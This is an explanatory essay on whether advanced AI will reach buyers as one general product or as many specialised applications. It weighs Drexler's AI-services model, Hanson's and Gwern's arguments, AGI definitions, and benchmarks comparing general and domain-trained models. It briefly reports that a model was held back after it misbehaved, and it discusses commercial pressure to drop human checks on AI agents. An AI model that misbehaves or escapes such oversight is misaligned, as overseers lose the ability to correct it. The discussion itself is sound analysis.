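# Will advanced AI be sold as one general product or as many specialised applications?

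## What does it mean to sell general AI as one product?

A company that has trained a capable AI model can sell it as a general product, which all buyers use for all their tasks, or as applications, each built for one market or kind of work, such as legal research or programming. Forecasters disagree about which form will prevail as AI approaches human ability, and about what will reach the market before it gets there. Their disagreement centres on two claims. The packaging claim is that developers (the companies that train the leading general-purpose models) will not sell general AI as one product. The order claim is that useful systems for particular markets will appear before human-level AI, meaning AI that can do nearly all cognitive work as well as skilled people.

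How a company puts its AI together can decide whether a forecast comes true. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a prediction-market copy of a question from the forecasting site Metaculus, requires a "single unified software system" to pass several tests, including a two-hour Turing test with adversarial judges and the assembly of a model car from written instructions. A set of specialised sub-systems "cobbled together" does not qualify. A company could therefore sell a product whose sub-systems together pass every test, and the question would stay open. Developers face the same issue when they plan a release, since publishing a model for anyone to download is very different from selling one narrow application built on it.

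### From a model to a product

Confusion about the word "model" undermines much of the argument. Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, screened 896 academic papers, reviewed more than 80 regulatory and technical documents, and found that even standards bodies do not clearly separate a model from what surrounds it. They define a model as trained parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, together with the architecture that determines how a computer applies those numbers to an input. They define a system as one or more models, an interface to the outside world, and the configuration that joins the parts. Customers nearly always buy a system.

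The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 independent experts, describes the steps from raw data to a finished system. Developers first collect and clean huge amounts of text, images and other material. In pre-training, they train a model on this data for weeks or months, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, to produce a base model with broad knowledge. They then fine-tune the model by training it further on a smaller set of data or tasks, such as a collection of radiological images. Next, engineers connect it to other components, such as a chat window, a filter for harmful requests, web search, or software that lets the model plan over many steps and use tools. The company can then use the system internally, sell it to the public, or sell access to the model through an API, which lets other firms' software send requests to the model.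 A firm that rents a model this way and sells a product built on it, such as a customer-service chatbot, is an application company.

Either the model or the product can be general, and one does not imply the other. A general-purpose model (also known as a foundation model) can do many kinds of task, with or without further adaptation. A specialised model has been trained, or heavily retrained, for one field or task. Under Sun and colleagues' definition, a chatbot's standing instructions and the database it looks things up in are outside the model, but a small adapter attached by fine-tuning is part of it. A company can turn one model into both a contracts assistant and a homework tutor by changing only the instructions, documents and screens, so a narrow product may run on a general model. A Chinese court also distinguished the model from the system around it in the AlienChat case, which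 Sun and colleagues discuss. It convicted the developers of a chat application over obscene output because it traced the output to their own system-level components and not to the underlying model.

A company that sells an AI product also has to run it. The cost of running a trained model, called inference cost, recurs with each use, unlike the cost of training. *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (Rojas, 2026) lists OpenAI's November 2026 prices per million tokens (words or pieces of words) as $8 for input and $40 for output on Astra, the more capable model, and $2 and $10 on Sol. A job that reads 200,000 tokens and writes 50,000 would cost a customer $3.60 on Astra and $0.90 on Sol. OpenAI's own costs may be quite different from these prices, but a fourfold gap gives a seller good reason not to use its largest model for every feature.

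### Two claims that can come apart

The packaging claim is about the form in which general AI reaches buyers, and the order claim is about timing. If lawyers, programmers and radiologists buy separate tools for ten years, and a developer then releases a human-level assistant that replaces all those tools, the order claim would be right and the packaging claim wrong. The reverse would be true if a developer built a human-level model before any specialised tool was worth its cost, then sold the model through separate products for banks, hospitals and schools.

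"General AI" can mean today's general-purpose models or human-level AI. Anyone can check against the market whether today's models are sold as one product, but a claim about how human-level AI will be sold is a forecast, for which today's market is evidence only by analogy.

### Five ways to market

| Outcome | What buyers find | Does the packaging claim hold? |
|---|---|---|
| One model sold as one product | One assistant for everyone | No |
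| One model sold as many applications | Separate tools, same model inside | Yes |
| Many specialised models sold separately | Separate tools, different models inside | Yes |
| Many models behind one interface | One assistant for everyone | No |
| A general model kept for internal use | At most, the things its developer makes with it | Only because nobody sells it |

A general chatbot sold as one product often runs on more than one model. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a fast model for most questions, a slower reasoning model for harder ones, and a router that chooses between them based on the difficulty of the request, the need for tools and the user's explicit wishes. This is many models behind one interface, although OpenAI gave them a single name. OpenAI also planned to merge these abilities into a single model. A service that makes this change moves to a different row of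 the table, though its customers may not notice.

Routing can also happen inside a model. In a "mixture-of-experts" design, a routing mechanism sends each piece of input to some of the model's internal parts. Sun and colleagues count this design as one model, because the parts produce each output together and do not work alone. GPT-5's fast and reasoning models could each answer a question alone, so they count as two models by this test.

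A coding agent that runs on the same model as the chatbot is an example of one model sold as many applications. An agent is a system that pursues a goal over many steps, using tools, and the European Commission treats a typical one as a system with a general-purpose model inside. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents the same pair of models in ChatGPT Work, in the coding tool Codex and through the API. The products can get a model at different times. Schenck (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.1 Sol with Astra-like performance on a budget*, reported that GPT-6.1 Sol came to ChatGPT Work and Codex in September 2026, but not yet to the ordinary chat product.

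According to Rojas, subscribers on the Plus, Pro, Enterprise and Edu plans all get the new models in both ChatGPT Work and Codex. This makes it harder to say whether they are buying one product or two, because a single subscription covers both tools. The fairest test is probably whether buyers choose and pay for the tools separately. By that test, this bundle is closer to a general product than its separate names suggest.

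The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structure of proteins and other biological molecules, as general-purpose because researchers can adapt models like it to other tasks, such as predicting how proteins interact or designing small peptides. That label is defensible, since AlphaFold 3 is general within molecular biology. But the packaging claim concerns markets across the economy, and AlphaFold 3 can't help with work outside its field, such as drafting a contract, so "specialised" fits better here.

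A self-driving car is an application whatever model steers it. Its maker may have trained a model specifically for driving, in which case the car belongs with the specialised models, or fine-tuned a general-purpose model, in which case the car is one more application of that model. Passengers can't see this difference, and it doesn't affect the packaging claim.

Some writers describe systems that go much further than a router in putting many models behind one interface. *How AGI could end up being many different specialized AIs* describes a manager AI that contracts tasks out to expert AIs, much as a corporation divides its work. ("AGI", artificial general intelligence, usually means AI with roughly human breadth.) Eric Drexler's AI services model, from a report for the Future of Humanity Institute, treats general AI as a growing collection of task-focused services. If a company sold the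 manager and its experts as one assistant, that would count against the packaging claim, but the assistant might still fail the Metaculus requirement for a unified system.

Finally, a developer may have a general model but sell no product based on it. Schenck mentions that OpenAI sent GPT-6.1 Astra back for more work after it misbehaved, so the model had been trained but no product using it was on sale. A developer may also use such a model for its own research or software, where outsiders see little of it. In such cases, the packaging claim is literally true but uninformative.

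### What would count as evidence

The main evidence for or against the packaging claim is what people keep buying once they have a good general product. The claim gains support if law firms, hospitals and engineering firms whose staff all use a general assistant still pay for separate specialised tools, and loses support if they cancel them. A long list of applications is weaker evidence than it seems, because many of them could lose their customers when the next general model comes out.

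The claim that specialised applications will come before human-level AI has to be more precise before any evidence can count against it. On a weak reading, it means only that some useful product for some market will come first, and AlphaFold 3 is enough to settle that. The stronger reading, which is worth debating, is that applications will do most of the skilled work in whole fields while AI still falls well short in others. It would be supported if AI took over different fields at widely separated dates. *AGI is not a milestone*, a 2025 essay, predicts this pattern and argues that capabilities may be general but people have to make them useful largely one domain at a time.

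In the opposite pattern, applications in many fields would stall just short of good enough, then succeed together once a human-level model arrives. Self-driving cars show how this might happen. *When We Forecast AGI, Do We Mean In The Lab*, a 2023 post, uses them to illustrate that many years can separate a system that handles 99% of a job from one that handles all of it. According to the post, though, the 99% version is already worth money in many jobs if it fails gracefully. The likelihood of this pattern therefore depends largely on whether the last 1% in each field requires general intelligence or only more work on that field.

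### Which human level?

The verdict on the order claim also moves with the definition of human-level AI, and the published definitions differ by more than wording.

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI with at least the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It scores ten cognitive abilities, each worth 10% of the total. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%, and both got zero for storing new long-term memories. The definition deliberately leaves out specialist know-how, so an AI could score 100% and still be unable to do a tax lawyer's job. Human-level AI in this sense could therefore arrive earlier than AI that matches skilled people at nearly all cognitive work, which would leave specialised systems less time to reach human level first.

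*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) proposes comparing AI with a representative sample of adults who have at least finished secondary school. An AI could beat the median person on all ten of the paper's faculties years before it reaches the 99th percentile on all ten. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) rejects this approach because people vary too much for "human" to be a fixed standard. That objection seems too strong here, since stating a sample and a percentile does fix a standard. Burnell and colleagues would also test the whole system, including its built-in tools, because isolating the core model is becoming impractical. The same model could therefore reach human level in one product but not in another.

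Economic definitions of AGI complicate the claim that specialised applications will come first. In 2018, OpenAI defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". *AGI is not a milestone* objects that this describes the state of the world more than any AI system. The definition also makes the order claim nearly true by definition, because AI could hardly outperform people at most paid work without first doing so in some markets. Hendrycks and colleagues mention another definition, reportedly used by OpenAI and Microsoft, of AI that can generate $100 billion in profit. They reject it because a narrow technology like the iPhone can earn billions. Under that definition, specialised applications that earned $100 billion would themselves count as reaching AGI, so they could not be said to come before it.

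*AGI is Here*, a post from February 2026, used one of the more permissive definitions. It said that "minimum viable AGI" had arrived with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3, because they could reason, plan, pursue goals and make a meaningful attempt at most human tasks. One commenter wanted a stricter standard, a system that beats half of human participants at every computer task anyone can define. If the post is right, human-level AI arrived before applications had taken over most of the skilled work in most fields, so the strong order claim is already false. By the commenter's standard, the claim could still turn out to be true.

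The arrival of general AI can also be dated either from when it first works in a laboratory or from when it is cheap enough for wide commercial use. *When We Forecast AGI, Do We Mean In The Lab* contrasts a human-level AI that costs $1,000 an hour to run, which would be a laboratory curiosity, with one that costs $1 an hour, which would transform the economy. By its 2023 estimates, hardware gave about 27% more computation per dollar each year and algorithms doubled in efficiency every nine months. Together these would cut the cost roughly tenfold every two years (about 1.6 times 6.3), so the fall from $1,000 to $1 would take six years. Cheaper specialised systems could hold the market throughout that period, so the order claim could be false by the laboratory date but true by the commercial one. The gap may well be shorter now. Schenck reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol came close to the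 performance of GPT-6 Astra at one-fifth of the cost.

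## Why did some forecasters expect many separate AI services?

Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, made the fullest case for expecting general AI to take the form of many services. Most discussion of advanced AI at the time assumed that researchers would eventually build a single machine mind, which would improve itself until it outperformed people at everything. Drexler thought this assumption was left over from the years before AI worked well, when people had no capable systems to study and imagined an idealised decision-maker modelled on themselves. By 2019 they could study real systems, which came out of ordinary research and development and each did a particular task, such as translating text or recognising faces.

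Drexler uses "AGI agent" to mean a single autonomous system that contains all its abilities, including the ability to acquire new ones, and that modifies itself as it operates. The general-purpose models that developers now sell access to don't fit this definition, because developers train them and decide when to change them. So even if Drexler is right that there is little commercial reason to build AGI agents, he could be wrong to expect a separate system for each task.

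### The argument from services

The argument starts with what buyers want, which is something that will drive a car, care for a patient or prove a theorem. Buyers judge a product by how well and how reliably it does the job, and by the time, money and effort it takes to get. Scientists may build an artificial mind out of curiosity, but a hospital or an army has no reason to pay for one if it can get the same services some other way.

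Drexler's next premise is that no single service needs every ability. Some abilities, such as understanding physics or knowing what behaviour people will accept, are useful in almost every service, but a system that proves theorems doesn't need to be able to steer a vehicle. Buyers as a group, however, want every kind of service and keep wanting new ones, so somebody needs a general ability to extend the range of services.

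Drexler thinks that developing new services needn't require a general agent. The work has familiar stages. Someone works out what the service is for, designs and builds it, tests it, puts it into use, collects feedback and upgrades it. AI can take over these stages gradually, as it takes over other work. A developer that had automated all of them could produce new services on demand, so its development process would be general even if each product was as narrow as buyers wanted.

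In a 2018 talk with the same title as the report, Drexler supported this step by distinguishing learning from competence. People call a child intelligent for learning quickly. They call an expert intelligent for solving hard problems, which the expert could still do without being able to learn anything more. Machine learning already separates the two, since a developer can train a system and then run it without further learning. A company can therefore keep its general learning methods in the laboratory and sell the trained systems they produce.

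Self-driving cars show why a company might prefer to train its systems centrally. A fleet of N cars that send their data to a central laboratory gathers experience N times as fast as one car learning from its own trips. The laboratory can then test an upgrade before any customer uses it, and spread the cost of training over every car. Drexler's report gives the example of Tesla, which was then making about 100,000 suitably equipped cars a year. Pooling data also favours whichever company already has the most customers for a service, so it is a better argument for separate services than for many competing suppliers of each.

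Drexler concludes from these premises that an AGI agent would add little, because a sufficiently developed set of services could do whatever the agent could do, including inventing further services. He also thinks that combining the functions in one agent would only make them look simpler, and that the agent would be harder to build because it would need all the same functions plus some way to fit them into one self-modifying system.

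The claim about difficulty is weaker than the claim about value. Someone with one service that makes plans and another that carries them out might connect the two without much difficulty. Drexler's main reason for thinking this would be hard is that an AGI agent is widely expected to need conceptual breakthroughs, but this doesn't show what the missing breakthrough is.

He thinks people will probably build AGI agents unless someone actively prevents it, because so many want to and because advanced services would make the job easier. But he predicts that the agents will come late, when AI services already perform above human level. Much of his interest in this order concerns safety, but his prediction is also a strong version of the order claim. If a complete collection of services counts as human-level AI, this version is nearly true by definition, as the order claim is under OpenAI's 2018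 definition of AGI.

### How the services would fit together

Narrow services are not much use for broad jobs unless something can combine them. Drexler points out that engineers routinely combine specialised components. A self-driving car that talks to its passengers needs vision, planning, speech recognition and a way to interpret what they say, and its makers build these as separate components. Drexler thinks people find it hard to extend this approach to general AI because they start by imagining a single all-round intelligence and then wonder how to divide it, instead of starting with the parts as engineers do.

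Drexler's most detailed example is a system that designs machines. One component talks with the client and turns sketches and remarks into an informal description. Another turns that description into a technical specification and asks the client about anything unclear. A third repeatedly proposes designs, simulates them and scores them against the specification. A shared library stores the good designs for reuse. Human engineering teams divide the work in much the same way. Drexler expects real systems to divide it further, because the methods for designing a computer chip have little in common with those for designing an aircraft's frame.

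Drexler also uses conversation and driving to explain his main doubt about training one system to do everything. In end-to-end training, a developer trains a whole system on the final result without specifying the steps in between. Drexler accepts that this works impressively on a single task, such as a video game. But he doubts that anyone could choose one final result for a system that has to be witty, drive well and do AI research, given that researchers had trouble getting skills to transfer even between similar games. He would rather train separate components in depth and use them in many services. For example, children seldom chase balls into the road but often chase them in playgrounds, so a car would benefit from a component that had learned about children away from roads.

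A large collection of services also needs a way to find the right one for each request. Drexler's proposal relies on a standard technique in neural networks, which represent a word, a picture or a product as a vector, a long list of numbers, so that similar things end up close together. His system would place tasks and services in one such space. It would convert a request into a vector q, compare q with the stored vector s for each service, and call the service that matches best. A common measure of closeness is cosine similarity:

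cos(q, s) = (q · s) / (|q| |s|)

The cosine similarity of two vectors is 1 when they point the same way, and close to 0 for two random vectors in a space with many dimensions. A request to find buildings in a photograph of a desert would have a vector close to those of services for analysing images, and closer still to those of any that specialise in deserts. If no service was close enough, the request would pass to a slower layer that uses more resources to train a new one. The method already worked at large scale, since Alibaba was using it to match customers with products across billions of items.

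Drexler adds that the collection would include a service for coordinating the others and giving users a seamless interface to them. Like the manager AI and its experts, the whole collection could then reach customers as one assistant, which would count against the packaging claim. Drexler's argument is about how developers will assemble general AI, and concluding that the services will be sold separately would also require an economic argument.

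### Hanson's argument from tools and firms

The economist Robin Hanson was sceptical of general AI systems long before Drexler's report. In his 1997 post *Is Software Generality Overrated?*, he suggested that people might go on doing the most general reasoning while computers took over routine, specific tasks. Computers would get faster, but people would also get better at general work, so the boundary between them might move slowly. That forecast looks poor now that general-purpose models do a lot of reasoning that isn't routine.

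His later argument doesn't depend on people keeping that role. In a September 2019 interview, AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he said that most of the value of tools comes from the many specific ones, and relatively little from the few most general. He sees the same pattern in what people learn at school and at work, and in what gives one company or country an advantage over another. If intelligence follows it too, a capable AI system will consist of a great many tools, none of them fully general.

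Hanson thinks innovation follows the same pattern. The speed and efficiency of the best locomotives rose fairly smoothly from about 1800, and the biggest jumps made up a small part of the total gain. Similarly, the most-cited papers in every academic field receive only a modest share of its citations. Big ideas usually need many smaller ones before they work.

Hanson admits that intelligence could be an exception. If it had only ten pieces, each would be a big discovery, and researchers might not have found them yet, but if it has 100,000, no single discovery will matter very much. He suspects that people who expect ten are thinking of subjects like mathematics, where a few elegant results seem to explain everything. He thinks competition between companies or animals is a better guide. He would reconsider if he saw evidence that a single innovation had greatly improved a system's performance.

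Pre-training on huge amounts of text is the obvious candidate for a single large advance, because it improved AI's performance in programming, law and translation together. It came with many smaller improvements in chips, data and fine-tuning, so Hanson could still call it one big step among thousands. But in the same interview he put human-level AI at least a century away, which now looks far too long. He based both forecasts partly on the belief that progress comes in small steps, so his error about the date should also lower confidence in his forecast about tools.

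The third part of his case concerns the size of firms. In *How Lumpy AI Services?*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson compares the fear of a few all-powerful AI systems with Marx and Engels' prediction that a monopolist would take over each industry and the monopolists would merge into a few giants. Most scholars now doubt that firms would grow that large even without regulation. Economists explain much of this by how firms choose between making things and buying them. A firm tends to make something itself if the work needs close coordination with its main decisions or would be hard to specify in a contract. Otherwise it does better to buy. A company that sells legal AI could buy translation from a supplier if both can agree on what a good translation is, but would have reason to build its own if the right translation depended on the strategy of the case.

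The next question is whether there are large groups of tasks that cost much less to do together than apart. Hanson reads Drexler's critics as saying that there are. He replies that people have long overestimated how easy it is to run huge firms, and that beginning programmers make the same mistake about large software systems with little internal structure. Even the best machine-learning systems have a lot of structure, he says, and bigger ones will need more.

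The comparison with firms may not carry over to models, though it is a sensible place to start. Big firms struggle partly because it is expensive to coordinate thousands of people who know different things. A model that has learned both law and translation has no separate specialists to coordinate. Hanson also lists forces that push technology companies to grow whether or not size makes them efficient, including patent pools, the fixed cost of complying with regulation, and taxes on trade between firms but not within them. A developer could become very large for those reasons even if Hanson is right about tasks.

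### Do most businesses need a large model?

*Practical/economic reasons why companies might not want to build AGI systems*, a post on a forum for effective altruists, makes a simpler commercial argument that doesn't depend on the nature of intelligence. It observes that most companies that use machine learning run fairly simple models, and says that no competent data scientist would choose a sophisticated model where a simple one would do. Making a model larger also brings diminishing returns, because its training error usually falls as a power of its size. For instance, if each doubling in size cut the error by a tenth, the first doubling would reduce it from 100 to 90. The second would add twice as much to the model's size but reduce the error only from 90 to 81.

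The post also raises the problem of testing. A company can write tests for a product that does a few things, but it is hard to say which tests would show that a product can do any task. On this view, most firms would do better to employ people for planning and buy technology for the work that machines do best.

The post also gives a counterargument. In software, a slightly better product can make far more profit, and the best search engine might earn a hundred times as much as the second best. An improvement from 97% to 98% could then be worth far more than one from 96% to 97%, and could pay for a much larger model.

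A more basic problem is that most of these reasons concern building a large model, which few buyers have to do. An insurer can rent a general-purpose model through an API and share the cost of training with thousands of other customers. This weakens the argument about testing less than the others, because the insurer still has to know that the model handles insurance claims properly. It may well pay an application company that has already tested this. That would support separate applications, though probably ones built on the same few models.

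### Would one system do the work better?

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher whose comments Hanson quotes in his post, disputed Drexler's premise that developers should build broad ability out of separate parts. He pointed out that systems trained end to end had beaten more structured ones in computer vision and language processing, and that robotics seemed to be heading the same way. Shah agreed that services would come first, because structured systems tend to be available sooner and need less computing power. But he expected a single system to outperform them at most tasks once someone could build one, which would make separate services a temporary stage.

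Drexler argued that end-to-end training needs a single objective, while a collection of unrelated tasks has many. In the 2018 talk he imagined one system learning organic chemistry, ancient Greek and the control of tennis-playing robots, and asked what its reward would be and "why do we think of that as one task?" Large language models are a partial answer. Developers first train them to predict text, and since people write about both chemistry and Greek, that one objective teaches both. It doesn't teach a robot to play tennis, which takes other data and fast physical control, so Drexler's doubt has held up better for tennis than for chemistry and Greek.

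His own report describes a Google system that translated between twelve pairs of languages with no more parameters (278 million) than a system for one pair, and its quality was reasonably close to that of the best single-pair systems. Those results would have given a translation company a strong reason to replace twelve models with one.

In *Comments on CAIS* (Comprehensive AI Services, Drexler's name for the AI services model), Ngo (2019) argued that many tasks can't be divided at all. Ngo's example was writing the comments themselves, which required an overall impression of Drexler's ideas, built up from conversations, essays and years of background knowledge. That impression kept changing during the writing, so it is hard to see how one service could do the understanding while another did the writing. Ngo accepts that general AI may have modules, but objects to requiring that people specify,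 or at least understand, what each module does, because training can find better divisions than people can. Defining a service as any useful piece of computation would be too broad, since each lobe of the human brain would then count as one.

Drexler has a good reply to part of this. A system that translates chemistry books well has to know chemistry, and ideally history and human motives too, but its only task is to turn one text into another. Similarly, a service that writes essays could hold the whole of Ngo's impression without becoming a general agent. But this reply weakens the case for training a separate model for each service. If a translation service has to know about nearly everything, its supplier already has most of what it needs to offer tutoring or legal research, even though these remain separate tasks.

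Ngo also argued that merging services should be cheaper if they need shared faculties, just as people use mostly the same mental faculties for everything they do. And the developer wouldn't have to retrain a merged system that picked up new tasks as quickly as people do.

Drexler proposed that separate services would share components. A developer could test a component for language or motion planning once and reuse it in many services. The services would otherwise have little in common, because organic chemistry, financial management and customer relations are largely separate bodies of knowledge, and a manager who coordinates them needs only a small part of each. Drexler also cites a mixture-of-experts translation model, whose thousands of internal parts came to specialise in different aspects of grammar and meaning although nobody had assigned them those roles. This example shows that specialisation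 is useful, but because the specialists are all inside one model, it is no reason to expect separate models, let alone separate products.

By this point the two disagree about how much of what a typical service needs is general language and reasoning ability, and neither offers an estimate. If the share is nine-tenths, services will be thin layers over a few general-purpose models, but if it is one-tenth, most will run on models of their own.

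Finally, Ngo argues that even if each service is narrow, the system that coordinates them would have to be general. To choose the right services for any new task and carry out a complicated plan, this overseer would need a broad understanding of the world and the ability to work over long periods. Ngo guesses that Drexler would build the overseer from bounded services too, in which case they would still disagree about whether tasks can be divided that way.

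### The price of keeping people involved

In Drexler's account of how services develop, people continue to help divide up goals and check plans. Peter McCluskey, another early critic whom Hanson quotes, considered the example of curing cancer, where people with AI assistance would split the work into narrower goals and confirm that each was compatible with human welfare. He thought this might delay a cure by anything from hours to months, compared with using a single agent for the whole job. He could not think of a realistic example in which the delay would create a strong incentive to use such an agent, though he found the cancer case "close enough to be unsettling".

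Drexler denies that anyone would hand over the whole of a goal like that. Even a single diagnostic test draws on many kinds of expertise, and research projects have to compete for funding on their likely benefits to patients as well as their technical merits. Laws and institutional rules already require human oversight of clinical work, so a faster agent would still have to wait for human checks. This seems right about medicine but is less persuasive for software or advertising, where a company that skips the checks can often release its product the same day.

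Gwern's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, first written before Drexler's report, gives a way to estimate how much such delays matter. It compares "tool AIs", which give people information and leave the action to them, with "agent AIs", which act. By Amdahl's law, if people account for a fraction h of the time a process takes, and AI speeds up everything else without limit, the whole process can run at most 1/h times as fast. A trading firm whose staff account for half the time before each trade can therefore at most double its speed, however good its software becomes.

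The bottleneck also gets worse as AI improves. Checks that take up 10% of a project today will take up half of it once the other work runs nine times faster, so there is more to gain from removing them. McCluskey's month of checking would hardly matter in a ten-year research programme, but it would matter a lot if AI had cut the programme to two months.

Gwern adds that buyers want results more than advice. A driver asks for a good route only because the software can't yet drive the car. Chess shows how the human role can shrink. In "advanced chess", where people and programs play as teams, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later the players mostly chose among moves the program suggested, and from about 2007 victories increasingly came from exploiting human mistakes. Gwern accepts that regulation and fear of rare disasters may hold agents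 back in some fields, but expects the commercial pressure to persist.

The essay also argues that agents will be more intelligent than tools. An agent can choose which data to learn from, how long to work on a problem and when to consult a database. It can also choose to only answer questions, as a tool does, so it should never be worse than a tool, provided it has had enough experience to learn when acting doesn't help.

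Drexler can accept most of the economic argument. He counts many agents, including self-driving cars, as services, and expects AI to take direct control where speed decides the outcome, as in missile guidance and financial trading. He thinks leaders facing slower, higher-stakes decisions will ask AI for a set of good options and choose among them, because they have time and don't want to give up their authority. Both his view and Gwern's allow for a company that sells hundreds of narrow agents.

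The argument about intelligence is harder for Drexler to answer. He separates AI products from the work of developing them, but a system that chooses its own training data and improves its own design does that work itself. Customers' demand for results also tends to broaden products, even if they never become universal. A passenger who pays for a ride buys navigation, driving and vehicle maintenance together, while a driver might buy only a map.

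Gwern's forecast that companies would move from tools to agents has held up well. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on the If Anyone Builds It website, says that laboratories are making their AIs more agentic because it makes business sense and users want it. The site warns of the dangers of advanced AI, so it is not a neutral source, but companies advertise their agents openly. In a later post, quoted in *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents*, Drexler says that he takes the importance of concerns about agents for granted.

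### What the services argument predicted

Drexler's report is mostly about what is possible and sensible, and it contains few forecasts that a reader could simply check later. But his report and Hanson's arguments both imply expectations about products. The table states these expectations in a form that can be tested against what happens in the market.

| Prediction | What would count against it |
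|---|---|
| Products for unrelated tasks run on separately trained models, because one model for both would cost more or do worse (Drexler) | The same general-purpose model leads in most fields at a similar price |
| Products gain new abilities through upgrades from a separate development process (Drexler) | Leading products acquire lasting new skills in customers' hands, without the developer's involvement |
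| For high-stakes decisions that allow time for thought, buyers want options to choose from (Drexler) | Buyers increasingly let AI make and carry out such decisions unsupervised |
| Most of the value of AI lies in many specific tools (AI Impacts' interview with Hanson) | One or two general products take most of what buyers spend |

One of these predictions could be wrong and the other right. If a few general-purpose models turned out to be best at nearly everything, Drexler would be wrong about what is inside the products, but companies might still sell those models as hundreds of applications. The most direct test of the prediction about how AI is sold is how buyers divide their spending between general and specialised products. That prediction could reasonably be called correct if specialised products, each made for one field or kind of work, received more than half of all spending on AI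 software, counting only spending on work that a general product on sale at the time could also do.

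## Do general models outperform models built for one field?

Drexler published his argument for separate services in January 2019, a month before OpenAI's first paper on GPT-2. Since then, developers have mostly trained one large model on general data and adapted it to particular jobs. Matthew Barnett, who writes about the economics of AI, argued in 2023 that this practice changes the cost of automating a task, and that Drexler had overlooked this change.

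Barnett gives a deliberately simple example in which automating any one task, such as translating, stacking boxes or driving, costs $1 trillion if the developer starts from nothing. Automating ten tasks this way costs $10 trillion. If the developer instead spends $999 billion on a general-purpose model and $1 billion adapting it to each task, ten tasks cost $1.009 trillion, about a tenth as much. The two methods cost the same for a single task, so the whole saving comes from sharing the general-purpose model across tasks.

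The saving depends on how much the tasks have in common. If a fraction s of the trillion dollars pays for things that every task needs, then the cost of n tasks, in trillions of dollars, is

s + n(1 − s)

Going by Barnett's figures, s, the share of the cost that is common to all tasks, is 0.999. If s were 0.9, ten tasks would cost $1.9 trillion. If it were 0.1, they would cost $9.1 trillion, too little below the $10 trillion cost of developing each separately to make sharing worthwhile. Drexler and Ngo were in effect disagreeing about the size of s.

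Barnett still expects plenty of specialised models, because a general one costs more to run. Once a developer has fine-tuned a model for a task, it has a reason to compress the model as far as acceptable quality allows. Barnett thinks a translation model could be far smaller than one that runs a company, since a chief executive benefits from knowing about nearly everything. If making a small translation model costs $1 million and saves a tenth of a cent per request, the model pays for itself after a billion requests. A popular translation service might reach that number, but a tool for a few thousand tax lawyers probably wouldn't. On this view, most specialised models will be smaller models derived from a few general ones.

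All of this assumes that the adapted general model does the job about as well as a model built for it.

### Finance and medicine against GPT-4

BloombergGPT was an early test of that assumption. Its makers trained the 50-billion-parameter model on a mixture of financial and general text so that it would do well at financial work. In *Are ChatGPT and GPT-4 General-Purpose Solvers for Financial Text Analytics?*, Li, Chan and colleagues (2023) compared it with GPT-4, which got only instructions and sometimes a few examples, and with small models that other researchers had fine-tuned for one dataset each. The scores below are out of 100. They show accuracy for the questions about accounts and, for the other tasks, the F1 score, which penalises both missed items and false alarms.

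| Task | GPT-4 | BloombergGPT | Small model trained for the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging the mood of financial news | 86 | 51 | 84 |
| Answering a series of questions about company accounts | 76 | 43 | 61 |
| Classifying headlines about commodities | 86 | 82 | 95 |
| Finding names in financial agreements | 57 | 61 | 83 |
| Identifying how names in company filings are related | 47 | No score | 56 |

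GPT-4 beat BloombergGPT on most of the tasks they shared, with the widest margins on tasks that required judgment or arithmetic. Small models were still clearly better at labelling and extracting information, but they could do much worse when trained on less similar text. One kind of model scored 83 at finding names after training on similar financial agreements, but only 17 after training on general text.

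Li and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may have performed better because it was larger. That makes the comparison a poor test of whether financial training helps. It still fairly tests Barnett's argument, because a developer that sells to every industry can afford a larger model than a company that sells to one.

There was a similar result in medicine in the same year. Med-PaLM 2 was a version of Google's general PaLM model with expensive fine-tuning on medical questions. *Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?* (2023) reported that GPT-4, which had no such fine-tuning, beat Med-PaLM 2 by large margins on medical exam questions. GPT-4 did need carefully designed prompts, so some of the work of specialising the model had moved from training to prompt design.

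General models have kept this lead on medical text. *LiveMedBench* (2026) tested 38 models and found that general-purpose ones consistently outperformed medical ones, although the medical ones did well for their size. *Benchmarking large language models for HIV medical decision support* got a similar result but warned against concluding that medical training is useless, because the medical models also differed from the general ones in age, design and scale of training.

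A better test of retraining is to compare the same model before and after it. Sellergren, Kazemzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *An open vision-language model for diverse medical applications*, did this for MedGemma, which Google made by retraining its small open model Gemma 3 on medical data. On MedQA, a set of questions in the style of a medical licensing exam, the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 scored 74.9% and its medical version scored 86.2%, though the medical version's score also relied on extra computation when answering. Google's much larger general model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 93.9%. On a harder set of questions from outside the training data, Gemma 3 scored 15.7%, MedGemma 25.7% and OpenAI's o3 54.6%. Retraining thus improved the scores considerably, but larger general models scored higher still.

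### Programming contests

OpenAI ran the most direct comparison of general and specialised models from one company. *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes how OpenAI prepared a specialised system, o1-ioi, for the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a contest in which school students write programs to solve six hard problems. The company started with its general reasoning model, o1, and trained it further on programming problems using reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts.

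Engineers then built a selection procedure around the model. They split each problem into its scored subtasks and had the model write 10,000 programs for each subtask. They ran the programs on test inputs the model had also written, and grouped those that gave the same outputs. A scoring formula tuned on earlier olympiads ranked the groups and chose up to 50 programs to submit, the same limit as for human contestants.

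Both kinds of specialisation improved o1's rating on Codeforces, a website that rates contestants much as chess federations rate players. The extra training raised it from 1673 to 1807, and the full selection procedure raised it to 2214, better than 98% of competitors. But o3, OpenAI's next general reasoning model, reached 2724 without any selection procedure designed for programming.

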